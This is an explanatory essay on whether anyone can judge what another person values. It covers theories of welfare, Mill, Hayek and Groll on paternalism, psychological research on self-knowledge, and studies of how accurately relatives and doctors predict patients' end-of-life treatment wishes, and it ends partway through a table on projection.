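# Assigning Value on Behalf of Others: Who Knows What a Person Values, and How the Method Changes the Answer

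## What does it mean to assign value for someone else?

Assigning value on behalf of another person means deciding what something, such as a treatment, a year of life, a sum of money or an evening out, is worth to them. Relatives do it when they choose a treatment for a patient who can no longer speak. Donors do it when they rank charities by the good each one does for strangers. Health services put a number on life with a given illness to decide which drugs to pay for, and economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. Philosophers, economists and doctors have all asked whether anyone can do this well, but they often use different terms, so it helps to define a few first.

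A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not they have acted on it or said so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a particular person's evaluation of one thing against another. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman separates four everyday uses of the word in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012). A neighbour who "prefers" tea to coffee may enjoy tea more, judge it the better choice after considering the cost and the lost sleep, or simply pick it when offered both. The fourth use is favouring, as when a university gives some applicants a better chance than others. Hausman argues that economists mostly mean, and should mean, a judgement that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant.

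*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. A donation may be morally good and good for the recipient, but that leaves open whether it was good for the donor. What a person prefers can therefore differ from what is best for their welfare. For example, a mildly hungry woman who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger prefers to give it away, though she knows she'll be hungrier.

Nobody can observe welfare directly, and preferences are not much easier to observe. People therefore use a *proxy measure*, such as a price, a choice or a survey score, to stand in for them. Economists came to rely on choices for this reason. Many once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that no one could measure it accurately and that social scientists should settle for rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference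 by choice alone, though most economists did not go that far.

Modern cost-benefit analysis uses two proxies in sequence, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. Analysts treat willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something, as a sign of preference, and then treat satisfied preference as the measure of welfare. Willingness to pay is a less reliable sign of preference when wealth differs, because a rich buyer and a poor one may want the same thing equally and offer very different sums. Satisfied preference fails as a measure of welfare whenever people act for someone else's sake or want something because of a false belief.

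### Three theories of welfare

What the proxies are supposed to track depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, a division that goes back to Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they liked, such as the feeling of writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. Hedonists can reply that this intuition may be unreliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism because of this objection alone.

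Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that a preference is satisfied, in this technical sense, when the thing preferred comes about, even if the person feels nothing. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping that the stranger recovers, and never hearing of him again. If every desire counts, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which seems odd. To avoid such results, most desire theorists restrict which desires count. Some count only desires about one's own life. Others count only *informed* preferences, which a person forms with accurate information and some care, or *ideal* preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Fumagalli defends the informed version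 and thinks the ideal one is untenable.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, and that other things, such as being deceived, are bad for them. Critics call this elitist. One reply is a hybrid view, in which things on the list benefit a person only when that person also enjoys or wants them.

### A £60 concert ticket

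The three theories agree most of the time, since people tend to want and enjoy the things that usually appear on the lists. An invented case shows what happens when the theories disagree.

A friend buys Ana a concert ticket for £60. Ana would have paid at most £25 for it herself. Once the ticket is hers, the least she would sell it for is £45, which is her *willingness to accept*. Experimenters often find such gaps between buying and selling prices. Ana goes to the concert, and the next day she rates the evening 9 out of 10.

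| Measure | Ana's figure | Result for a £60 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £25 | £60 − £25 = £35 of waste |
| Willingness to accept | £45 | £60 − £45 = £15 of waste |
| Rating afterwards | 9 out of 10 | A success |

"Waste" here is what the friend spent minus the value Ana got from it. Economists have done the same calculation for real gifts. Ana and the concert are the same in every row.

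A hedonist would judge the ticket's value by Ana's rating, provided that the 9 measures her enjoyment and not her gratitude. Even then, the rating alone doesn't show how much the ticket added, because that depends on how much she would have enjoyed the evening without it. If she would have stayed at home with a book and rated that 8, the ticket added one point. The rating also doesn't show whether £60 spent some other way would have pleased her more.

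A desire theorist would start from the prices but would then have to choose between them. Parfit discusses a very similar problem. He imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. But if he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. If the preferences he ends up with determine which evening was better, then each was better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit's solution is to compare the strength of the preferences he would have had in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed home, then staying home was better for him.

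Ana's £25 reflects her preferences in a life without the ticket, and her £45 reflects her preferences in a life with it. Parfit's approach doesn't automatically favour either price, and a desire theorist might even come closer to the rating, if the rating shows how glad she is that she went. It also matters why she would have paid so little. If she had never heard the band, the £25 was a guess, and anyone who counts only informed preferences should give more weight to what she thinks now. But if she knew the band well and would rather have had new shoes, the £25 is about as well informed as a preference can be, and the £35 still counts as a loss.

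An objective list theorist would use none of the three figures directly. They would value the evening by what it contained, perhaps good music and time with a friend, and would treat Ana's prices and rating at most as evidence of that.

Hausman and McPherson think that economists can avoid choosing a theory of welfare. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare, not as what constitutes it, and consider the evidence good when people are looking after their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, divides this requirement into three assumptions: the person has true beliefs about the available options, can competently judge what is good for them, and is aiming at their own good. Ana's £25 would fail the third assumption if she were holding back money for her sister's rent.

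To tell when the assumptions hold, Hausman appeals to platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support other measures, including life-satisfaction surveys and objective indicators such as life expectancy. When the measures disagree, the account gives no reason to follow one over the rest. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that the account's defenders have yet to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. These objections don't affect the easy cases. If Ana had been willing to pay £70, her friend could have called the gift a success without taking a view about what welfare is. Judging the gift on her actual numbers requires such a view.

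### What "I know what you value" can mean

Suppose that the friend hands over the ticket and says, "I know what you like." That could be any of three claims.

It could be a *prediction* of what Ana would choose. The evidence for a prediction is her behaviour, and we can easily check it by offering her the ticket at £20, then at £30, and seeing when she stops buying. Predicting well doesn't require insight into Ana, so a ticket agency with good sales records might do it better than her closest friend.

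Assigning value for Ana could mean *interpreting* what she really values, despite what she says or does: "You always say concerts are a waste of money, but you love them." Her refusal to buy a ticket cannot refute this, because the claim is that her refusals are misleading. An honest interpreter therefore needs an independent reason to think that her choices don't reflect what she values. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances that make such a mismatch more likely: the person accepted a default, faced a complicated problem, had little experience of the matter, was the target of marketing, or had to weigh the present against the future.

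They illustrate the last with a small calculation. An investment costs 4 units of utility and pays back 6 one period later. The investor gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. Looking ahead, she halves both the cost and the benefit, gets −2 + 3 = +1, and plans to invest. When the day comes, the cost is immediate and the benefit is still in the future, so the sum is −4 + 3 = −1, and she doesn't invest. It is easy to predict that she will back out every time, but harder to say whether the plan or the backing out expresses what she wants, because her choices support both. Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices cannot settle such a case without further assumptions about what should count. They review six methods for identifying the preferences behind people's mistakes, including asking people directly, and call none of them ideal.

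Their target, though, is what they call "normative" preferences, which represent a person's true interests. That phrase conflates what a person really wants with what is in her interest. The woman with the sandwich wants to give it away and has made no mistake, but giving it away still isn't in her interest.

The friend's remark could also be a *judgement* that an evening out would be good for Ana. Making that judgement requires facts about how the evening would affect her and a theory of welfare that specifies which effects count. In *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), the philosopher Daniel Groll describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and whose doctors have told her that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within a year. Her friend Rob could predict with certainty that she will go tonight, agree that going is what she really wants, and still judge that it is bad for her. The doctors'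 evidence is about the damage to her ears and doesn't establish whether the music is worth that damage.

Being reliably right about one kind of claim is poor evidence of being right about another. For example, someone who can always guess what Ana will order in a restaurant hasn't shown that they know whether she should eat it.

### Inaccuracy, ignorance and lack of authority

People who doubt that others can assign value for them may have different complaints. The mildest is that the other party is often inaccurate, which can be measured. If friends usually miss Ana's price by £35, better information about Ana might shrink the error, and a friend who guessed well enough would answer the complaint.

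A more serious doubt is that the other party lacks the evidence to know, even when they guess right. A friend who guesses "£25" and happens to be correct has been lucky. Some philosophers treat what people say about their own preferences as reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind, and if that's right, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Idealised preferences, the ones a person would have after full and calm reflection, are even harder to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference sees no easy way to work them out from the person's actual preferences and circumstances. But the person concerned may also lack the evidence to know. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, with no conception of what either life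 would be like. He may know no better than his abbot what would suit him.

The last complaint is that the other party has no authority to decide, even with perfect knowledge. The philosopher David Estlund named the mistake of inferring authority from expertise in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange about whether economists should have more votes than other people. He answered the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund suggests that a claim to expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it, including many who are mistaken. He is writing about coercive law, and his test doesn't carry over neatly to private life, where the acceptance that matters most is that of the person whose life it is.

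In a closer case, from Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), a stroke patient called Bob understands that he needs a feeding tube to survive, but refuses it because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor should not operate, even if she thinks the operation would be good for him. He adds that if she weighs Bob's refusal against everything else and leaves him alone because it weighs the most this time, she has done what Bob wants because he wants it, but has still treated the decision as hers. This is also why an objective list theory doesn't license anyone to interfere. A person can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still hold a strict rule against forcing it on them.

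In his later paper, Groll puts the principle in terms of rights. Competent adults are sovereign over acting for their own good, and others need authorisation to do it for them. Rob therefore wrongs Fatima if he hides her car keys to keep her from the concert, and he wrongs her even if the keys he hides for that reason are his own. Groll argues that this doesn't condemn every present and donation, because givers can normally presume that their help is welcome. Giving becomes objectionable when they believe it isn't welcome or don't care. Ana's friend misjudged her price by £35 and did her no wrong. If the friend had taken the £60 from Ana's bank account to buy her the same ticket, the price and the rating would be unchanged, but Ana would have a real grievance.

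Someone can also have the authority to decide for another person without knowing what that person values. A father has the authority to decide whether his ten-year-old daughter goes to a loud concert, but he may decide badly. A *surrogate*, someone who makes decisions for a person who cannot make them, can have the legal right to choose a treatment but little idea of what the patient would have wanted.

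## Do people know their own values better than others do?

Most adults decide for themselves, and a common justification is that each person knows best what is good for them. This can be true even if Ana doesn't know her own values well, as long as she knows them better than her friend or her doctor does. Philosophers and economists have given four main arguments for this claim. The arguments have different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

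### Interest and local knowledge

The best-known argument comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that people care more about their own lives than anyone else does, except where someone is strongly attached to them, and that even the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than an onlooker has. Outsiders who overrule someone must therefore rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may be misapplied to the individual. Mill concludes that others may offer a person advice, and even press it on him, but "he himself is the final judge".

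Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, reads Mill as claiming that a competent adult will sometimes be wrong about his own good but is always more likely to be right about it than anyone else.

The exception for strong attachment matters because relatives make many of the decisions people make for each other. A wife may care about her husband's recovery as much as he does. The premise about interest then adds little support, and the argument depends on who knows more. Mill also thinks that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it judges mostly by its own tastes and so will probably interfere wrongly. Assuming that another person's preferences resemble one's own is called *projection*.

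The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) to argue against central economic planning, but his argument also applies to whether people know their own values best. Much useful knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", and each individual holds a different piece of it. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. A planner cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences matter to the decision. Hayek concedes that a panel of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but he replies that this is only a small part of what a good decision needs.

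This argument doesn't require Ana to have any special insight into her own mind. She knows that she has an early shift the morning after the concert and that her back hurts when she stands for long, and her friend may not. But a flatmate could easily know both, so this kind of knowledge isn't private in principle. Hayek also says that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them, but he assumes this without arguing for it.

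### First-person authority

Philosophers of mind argue that people have *privileged access* to their own mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as being in a better position than anyone else to know them. If what is good for Ana depends on what she wants, and she has privileged access to what she wants, then she is better placed than others to know what is good for her.

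Few philosophers now think people have perfect access to their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. He is wrong, so Kate has a false belief about her own attitude and has also failed to notice that she trusts her mother. A more popular view is that self-knowledge is fallible but more secure than knowledge of the outside world. This view is most plausible for sensations such as pain, where many philosophers see no difference between how the feeling seems and how it is.

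Wanting something is a harder case. To want lemonade is partly to be disposed to go to the fridge if you think there is some there, and to be pleased at the prospect of drinking it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian asked how anyone could have privileged knowledge of a state like that. Looking inward doesn't seem to reveal what a person would do in other circumstances. Ana could infer what she wants from her past behaviour, but a friend could make the same inference. Some philosophers reply that her inference could still be privileged. Gilbert Ryle thought the difference was at most one of degree. Even on his view, Ana would usually know more than her friend, because she is always around to observe her own behaviour.

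In *Authority and Estrangement*, as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), Richard Moran says a person can know her own attitudes without basing that knowledge on evidence or self-observation. Some philosophers with related views add that beliefs and intentions are commitments a person makes. If Ana resolves to put her sister's rent before concerts, she knows this because she decided it. A friend may correctly predict that she'll weaken and still be wrong about what she has resolved.

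Another explanation, a deflationary one sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, is that we defer to what people say about their own minds because our social conventions require it. Answering "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" breaks those conventions. If this explanation is right, people do have authority about their own minds, but that authority isn't evidence that they are accurate.

### A person's good has to engage them

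The fourth argument concerns what can count as good for someone. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with "what he would find in some degree compelling or attractive". Otherwise, he thought, our conception of the person's good would be "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates this with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Telling Ann that these things are good in themselves for her seems badly wrong.

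Philosophers disagree about whether a person must value a thing for it to be good for her. Fanciullo objects to this requirement because infants and dogs can't value anything in the relevant sense, yet health and happiness are surely good for them. He also imagines someone who enjoys eating, dancing and reading all day but doesn't value enjoyment. It would be strange to say that her life goes no better than one spent staring at a wall. He therefore requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

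Under either version, if nothing about concerts appeals to Ana, her friend can't establish that they are intrinsically good for her by pointing out how good they are for other people. But the requirement leaves open who can best predict her responses. A music teacher may know better than a bored pupil whether the pupil will come to love Bach. Railton's sentence continues "at least if he were rational and aware". Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, in Railton's full theory, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want.

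### Do people know why they choose?

Psychologists have collected much evidence that people misread themselves. The most famous comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

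Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiments. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out no better. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Other factors may have mattered more to a particular shopper than position did.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about values from the experiment, because the stockings were identical and no one ended up with a pair she liked less. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Wilson had already accepted part of this criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes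 are conscious.

In another experiment from the 1977 article, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file on a job applicant and judge her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how much each fact had influenced them. Separate observers, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence a judgement. The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

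| Judgement | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The observers were about as accurate as the readers, both where the readers did well (0.98 for intelligence) and where they did badly. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what influences people. They think that someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests is mostly reasoning about why people enjoy parties, and uses private knowledge only to check quickly that his worst enemies weren't there.

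That would be a serious problem for first-person authority, but each correlation rests on only five facts, and the researchers averaged the answers across people. More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes or films, and then report how they had chosen. They compared these reports with a statistical model of each person's choices and found that people could describe their own choice process accurately. The researchers note that people might do this by looking back over their choices, as an outsider could. In practice, the source of the accuracy may not matter much, because outside a laboratory Ana has usually seen far more of her choices than anyone else has.

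In contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) found that for only 12.9% of 471 people, the food attribute they named as most important was also the one their choices implied was most important. Chance would produce about 11% agreement if all nine attributes were equally popular. But each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating the weights of nine attributes, so some of the mismatch may be measurement error.

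### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught people giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% even counting everyone who later said they had suspected something.

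Many participants then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as those of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. Choosing between strangers' faces has no consequences, so the result may not apply to more important choices. But the effect also occurred with jam and tea, when supermarket shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

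Careful questioning seems to help people a lot in understanding their own choices. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants describe how they had chosen. With that help, they detected 80% of the swaps. So people may have access to more of their reasons than they normally use, and an offhand explanation is weak evidence of what someone values.

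A false belief about a choice can also change what a person likes. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), people asked to choose and rate faces again gave higher ratings to the ones they wrongly believed they had picked. An outsider who records the later ratings would measure a real preference, but one the experimenter helped create.

### Predicting one's own feelings

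Ana's £25 offer for the concert was partly a forecast of how much she would enjoy it. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues studied such forecasts by asking assistant professors how happy they would be after getting tenure or being refused it. The professors expected to be much less happy for the first five years if they were refused than if they got it. But among people whose cases had already been decided, those refused tenure were about as happy as those who got it. The forecasts and the outcomes came from different people, which weakens the comparison, but the researchers found similar overestimates in other settings. They proposed that people underestimate how well they will explain away a disappointment.

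Researchers disagree about the size of this bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that many studies had asked people to predict their feelings about an event and later asked how they felt in general. When they made the two questions match, people's predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw.

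People who overestimate the difference between two options may still prefer the one they would enjoy more, but offer too much for it. Suppose Ana expects to rate a festival 9 out of 10 and a quiet weekend 5, but would actually rate them 7 and 6. She ranks the festival correctly but overestimates the difference by three points. If she will pay £10 for each extra point of enjoyment, she will offer £40 for the festival when the extra enjoyment is worth only £10 to her.

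### When someone else knows better

People who defend self-knowledge can reasonably reply to most of this evidence that showing Ana is wrong about herself doesn't show that anyone else is right. The observers in the job-applicant experiment were only as accurate as the readers. A friend who tells Ana that she doesn't know why she likes a band needs his own evidence about why she likes it.

But sometimes a stranger's experience predicts what a person will enjoy better than that person's own imagination does. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and this second group's errors were about half as large.

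Friends can also judge some of a person's traits better than the person can. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire compared 165 people's behaviour in laboratory tests with ratings from the people themselves, four friends of each and up to four strangers. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits such as intelligence and creativity, where people have a strong motive to flatter themselves. Everyone did equally well on traits such as talkativeness. This suggests that if Ana is considering a new job, a friend may be the better judge of whether she'd be good at it, and Ana of how much she'd dread it. It doesn't show that friends know what a person wants, because the study measured traits rather than values.

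Information about consequences is the clearest case. Suppose nobody has warned Fatima, the concert-goer in Groll's example, about her hearing. She thinks the risk of serious damage is 5%, and she would accept any risk up to 30% to keep going to concerts. The true risk is 60% without earplugs and 20% with them. Her doctor knows this but wrongly assumes she would accept only 10%.

| Who decides | Without earplugs (60% risk) | With earplugs (20% risk) |
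|---|---|---|
| Fatima, uninformed | Goes (mistake) | Goes (correct) |
| The doctor | Keeps her at home (correct) | Keeps her at home (mistake) |
| Fatima, informed | Stays at home (correct) | Goes (correct) |

"Correct" here means correct by Fatima's own standard. While she lacks the facts, the doctor decides better than she does in the case without earplugs, but worse in the case with them, because he is wrong about how much risk she would accept. Once he tells her the risks, she gets both cases right. Hayek saw the same choice in economics, between sending everybody's knowledge to a central authority and sending individuals the extra information they need. The doctor can explain a 60% risk in a minute, but Fatima would need much longer to convey what concerts mean to her.

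This solution is limited because people don't always use good information when they get it. Most of the women in the speed-dating study thought the profile and photograph would have been the better guide. Someone who distrusts a useful source may remain less accurate than an observer who trusts it.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

If the only reason to let adults run their own lives were Mill's argument that they are the best judges of their own good, evidence that someone else knew better would threaten their right to do so. Turner points out that Mill applied the same reasoning to politics, proposing extra votes for educated people because he thought them more competent. Turner thinks modern psychology could defeat Mill's absolute ban on *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choice for their own good without their consent. But Mill also argued that people and societies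 develop through free discussion and different ways of living. That argument doesn't depend on people knowing their own good best, although Turner thinks it supports only a general presumption against interference.

Groll's view that competent adults are sovereign over their own good doesn't depend on their knowing that good better than others do. If Ana's friend could predict perfectly which concerts she would enjoy, she would have an excellent reason to ask his advice, but he would still need her permission to spend her money on tickets.

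## How well do relatives, doctors and gift givers predict what someone wants?

Suppose that Bob, the stroke patient in Groll's example, had lost consciousness before anyone could ask him about the feeding tube, and his daughter had to decide for him. Under *substituted judgment*, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, so she would have to predict whether her father would have thought the surgery worth the risk. Under the *best-interests standard*, she would have to judge what is best for him. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) explains this as protecting and promoting the patient's health-related and other interests. The two rules conflict if she thinks that Bob would have refused a tube that would have done him good.

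American law generally directs surrogates to use substituted judgment, and the usual reason is respect for the choices the patient would have made while he still could. There is also a practical reason. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically best, and the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks against the benefits. Even a daughter who aims only at Bob's best interests may therefore have to predict what he values.

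### How researchers test surrogates

An unconscious patient can't say whether his daughter guessed right, so researchers recruit people who can still decide for themselves, describe hypothetical illnesses, and ask which treatments they would want. The surrogate separately predicts their answers. For example, they might be asked whether doctors should try to restart a patient's heart if he has been in a coma for months after a major stroke, is breathing with a machine, and is unlikely to wake up.

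*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), the best-known summary of this research, covers 16 studies that presented 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those who were simply next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

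Patients seem to expect much greater accuracy than this. *Substituted judgment* (1991) describes a study in which about nine in ten chronically ill elderly patients thought their family and their doctor would represent their wishes accurately. Actual agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, depending on who was predicting and whether the scenario was the patient's current health or worsening dementia. Only 16% of the patients had ever discussed resuscitation with the relative, and 7% with the doctor. Several other studies have found doctors even less accurate than relatives.

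Later reviews mostly agreed about the average. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, examined 25 studies and judged agreement poor, but warned that the methods were uneven and the results might not generalise. For dementia, Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, calculated a median accuracy of 71%, with about half the studies falling between 64% and 75%.

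The evidence is more mixed on whether talking helps. Clayton and colleagues list five studies in which some form of planning or conversation went with better predictions. In one of them, Sulmasy and colleagues (1998) studied 300 pairs and found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high after a detailed conversation. That would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 74%. But when Moorman surveyed 2,750 couples, the partners of people who had discussed their wishes were less often unsure but no less often wrong. Families who talk about dying may also differ from other families in ways that make prediction easier, so even the positive results don't prove that talking improved the predictions.

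Some errors may have little to do with how well the surrogate knows the patient. In a very small experiment that Clayton and colleagues describe, all the surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia correctly predicted what the patient wanted, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. A wife who knows her husband very well may still get his answer wrong if they picture different illnesses when they hear the word "dementia".

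The test is also imperfect because a fairly healthy patient has to predict what she would want in a coma or after a stroke. People often misjudge how they will feel in new circumstances. If she would answer differently next month, even a surrogate who knew her perfectly would score below 100%. But real surrogates have to decide while frightened or grieving, which could easily make them less accurate than they are in a survey.

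### Would a stranger do as well?

An accuracy of 68% is better than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers. A harder comparison is with always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the patient. If 70% of people would want treatment in some situation, predicting that every patient wants it will be right 70% of the time.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule, using the scenarios from their review that gave enough information. The rule, drawn from opinion surveys, was that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. Where a scenario gave no figure, the researchers went by whether it described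 the outlook in positive or negative terms. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed the surrogates' 68% accuracy across the whole review, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) got a similar result in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, a study of 401 patients aged 65 or over. The surrogates, whom the patients had chosen, were no more accurate than a model that predicted the most common answer for every patient. Neither a discussion nor an advance directive (a document recording the patient's wishes) improved the surrogates' accuracy.

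The figures in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) are enough to calculate the stranger's score exactly. The researchers interviewed 200 emergency patients in Michigan, none of whom was there for a stroke, and the person accompanying each one. Everyone considered four imaginary strokes, and one option for each was a drug that dissolves blood clots.

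| Choice | Patients' commonest answer | Stranger who always names it | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | Drug | 97.5% | 96% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | Drug | 90.5% | 87% |
| Drug or an ordinary clinical trial | Drug | 78.5% | 74% |
| Drug or a trial that adapts to its early results | Trial | 58% | 49% |

The stranger does best in every row, but he has the advantage of knowing which answer is most common. Without that knowledge, he could easily have picked the wrong answer in the last row. The surrogates scored 96% mostly because almost every patient wanted the drug. Only five patients refused it, and the surrogates correctly predicted just one of those refusals.

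Bryant and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.18 for the first choice and slightly below zero for the last. They caution that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people over 50 in Switzerland whose partners had taken the same survey. Almost everyone (94.6%) would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, but only 81.3% predicted their partner's answer correctly. Only 8.4% were wrong, and others said they had no idea. Respondents were much worse at predicting how important it was to their partner to choose where to die, and 41.8% were wrong even about whether it was important. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's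 wishes rather well or very well. The more confident respondents were somewhat more accurate, but they still made many mistakes.

A surrogate who scores no better than the stranger may still know something about the patient. Suppose that 70 out of 100 patients want a treatment and 30 don't. The stranger always says "treat", which is right for 70% of patients but wrong for all 30 who would refuse. Suppose surrogates are right about 52 of the 70 and 16 of the 30, or 68% overall. They say "don't treat" for 34 patients, and 16 of those (47%) would refuse, compared with 30% of all patients. A surrogate's "no" is therefore evidence that the patient would refuse, although in this example the patient is still slightly more likely to want the treatment.

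In *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) found that surrogates in 64 Swiss families were better than chance at distinguishing patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. Their accuracy was 85% in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment and 70% where most refused it, partly because surrogates who were unsure tended to guess "treat". Accuracy fell to 60% where opinion was split, which is where knowing the individual matters most.

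### Projection

Some of what looks like knowledge of another person may only be projection. Projection is hard to detect from accuracy alone, because relatives often resemble each other. If a husband and wife both dread pain, he can predict her answer by reporting his own.

Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, tried to separate the two. They recruited 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia: 30 married couples, 30 parents with a child and 30 pairs of siblings. Each person sorted 47 statements about dying, such as "I don't want to die alone", into nine piles from lowest to highest priority, then sorted them again as they thought their relative would. This method, called a Q-sort, makes people prioritize among statements they might otherwise all call important.

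| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A person's own ranking and their prediction for the relative | 0.68 |
| The prediction and the relative's actual ranking | 0.42 |
| The same, after removing the influence of the person's own ranking | 0.26 |

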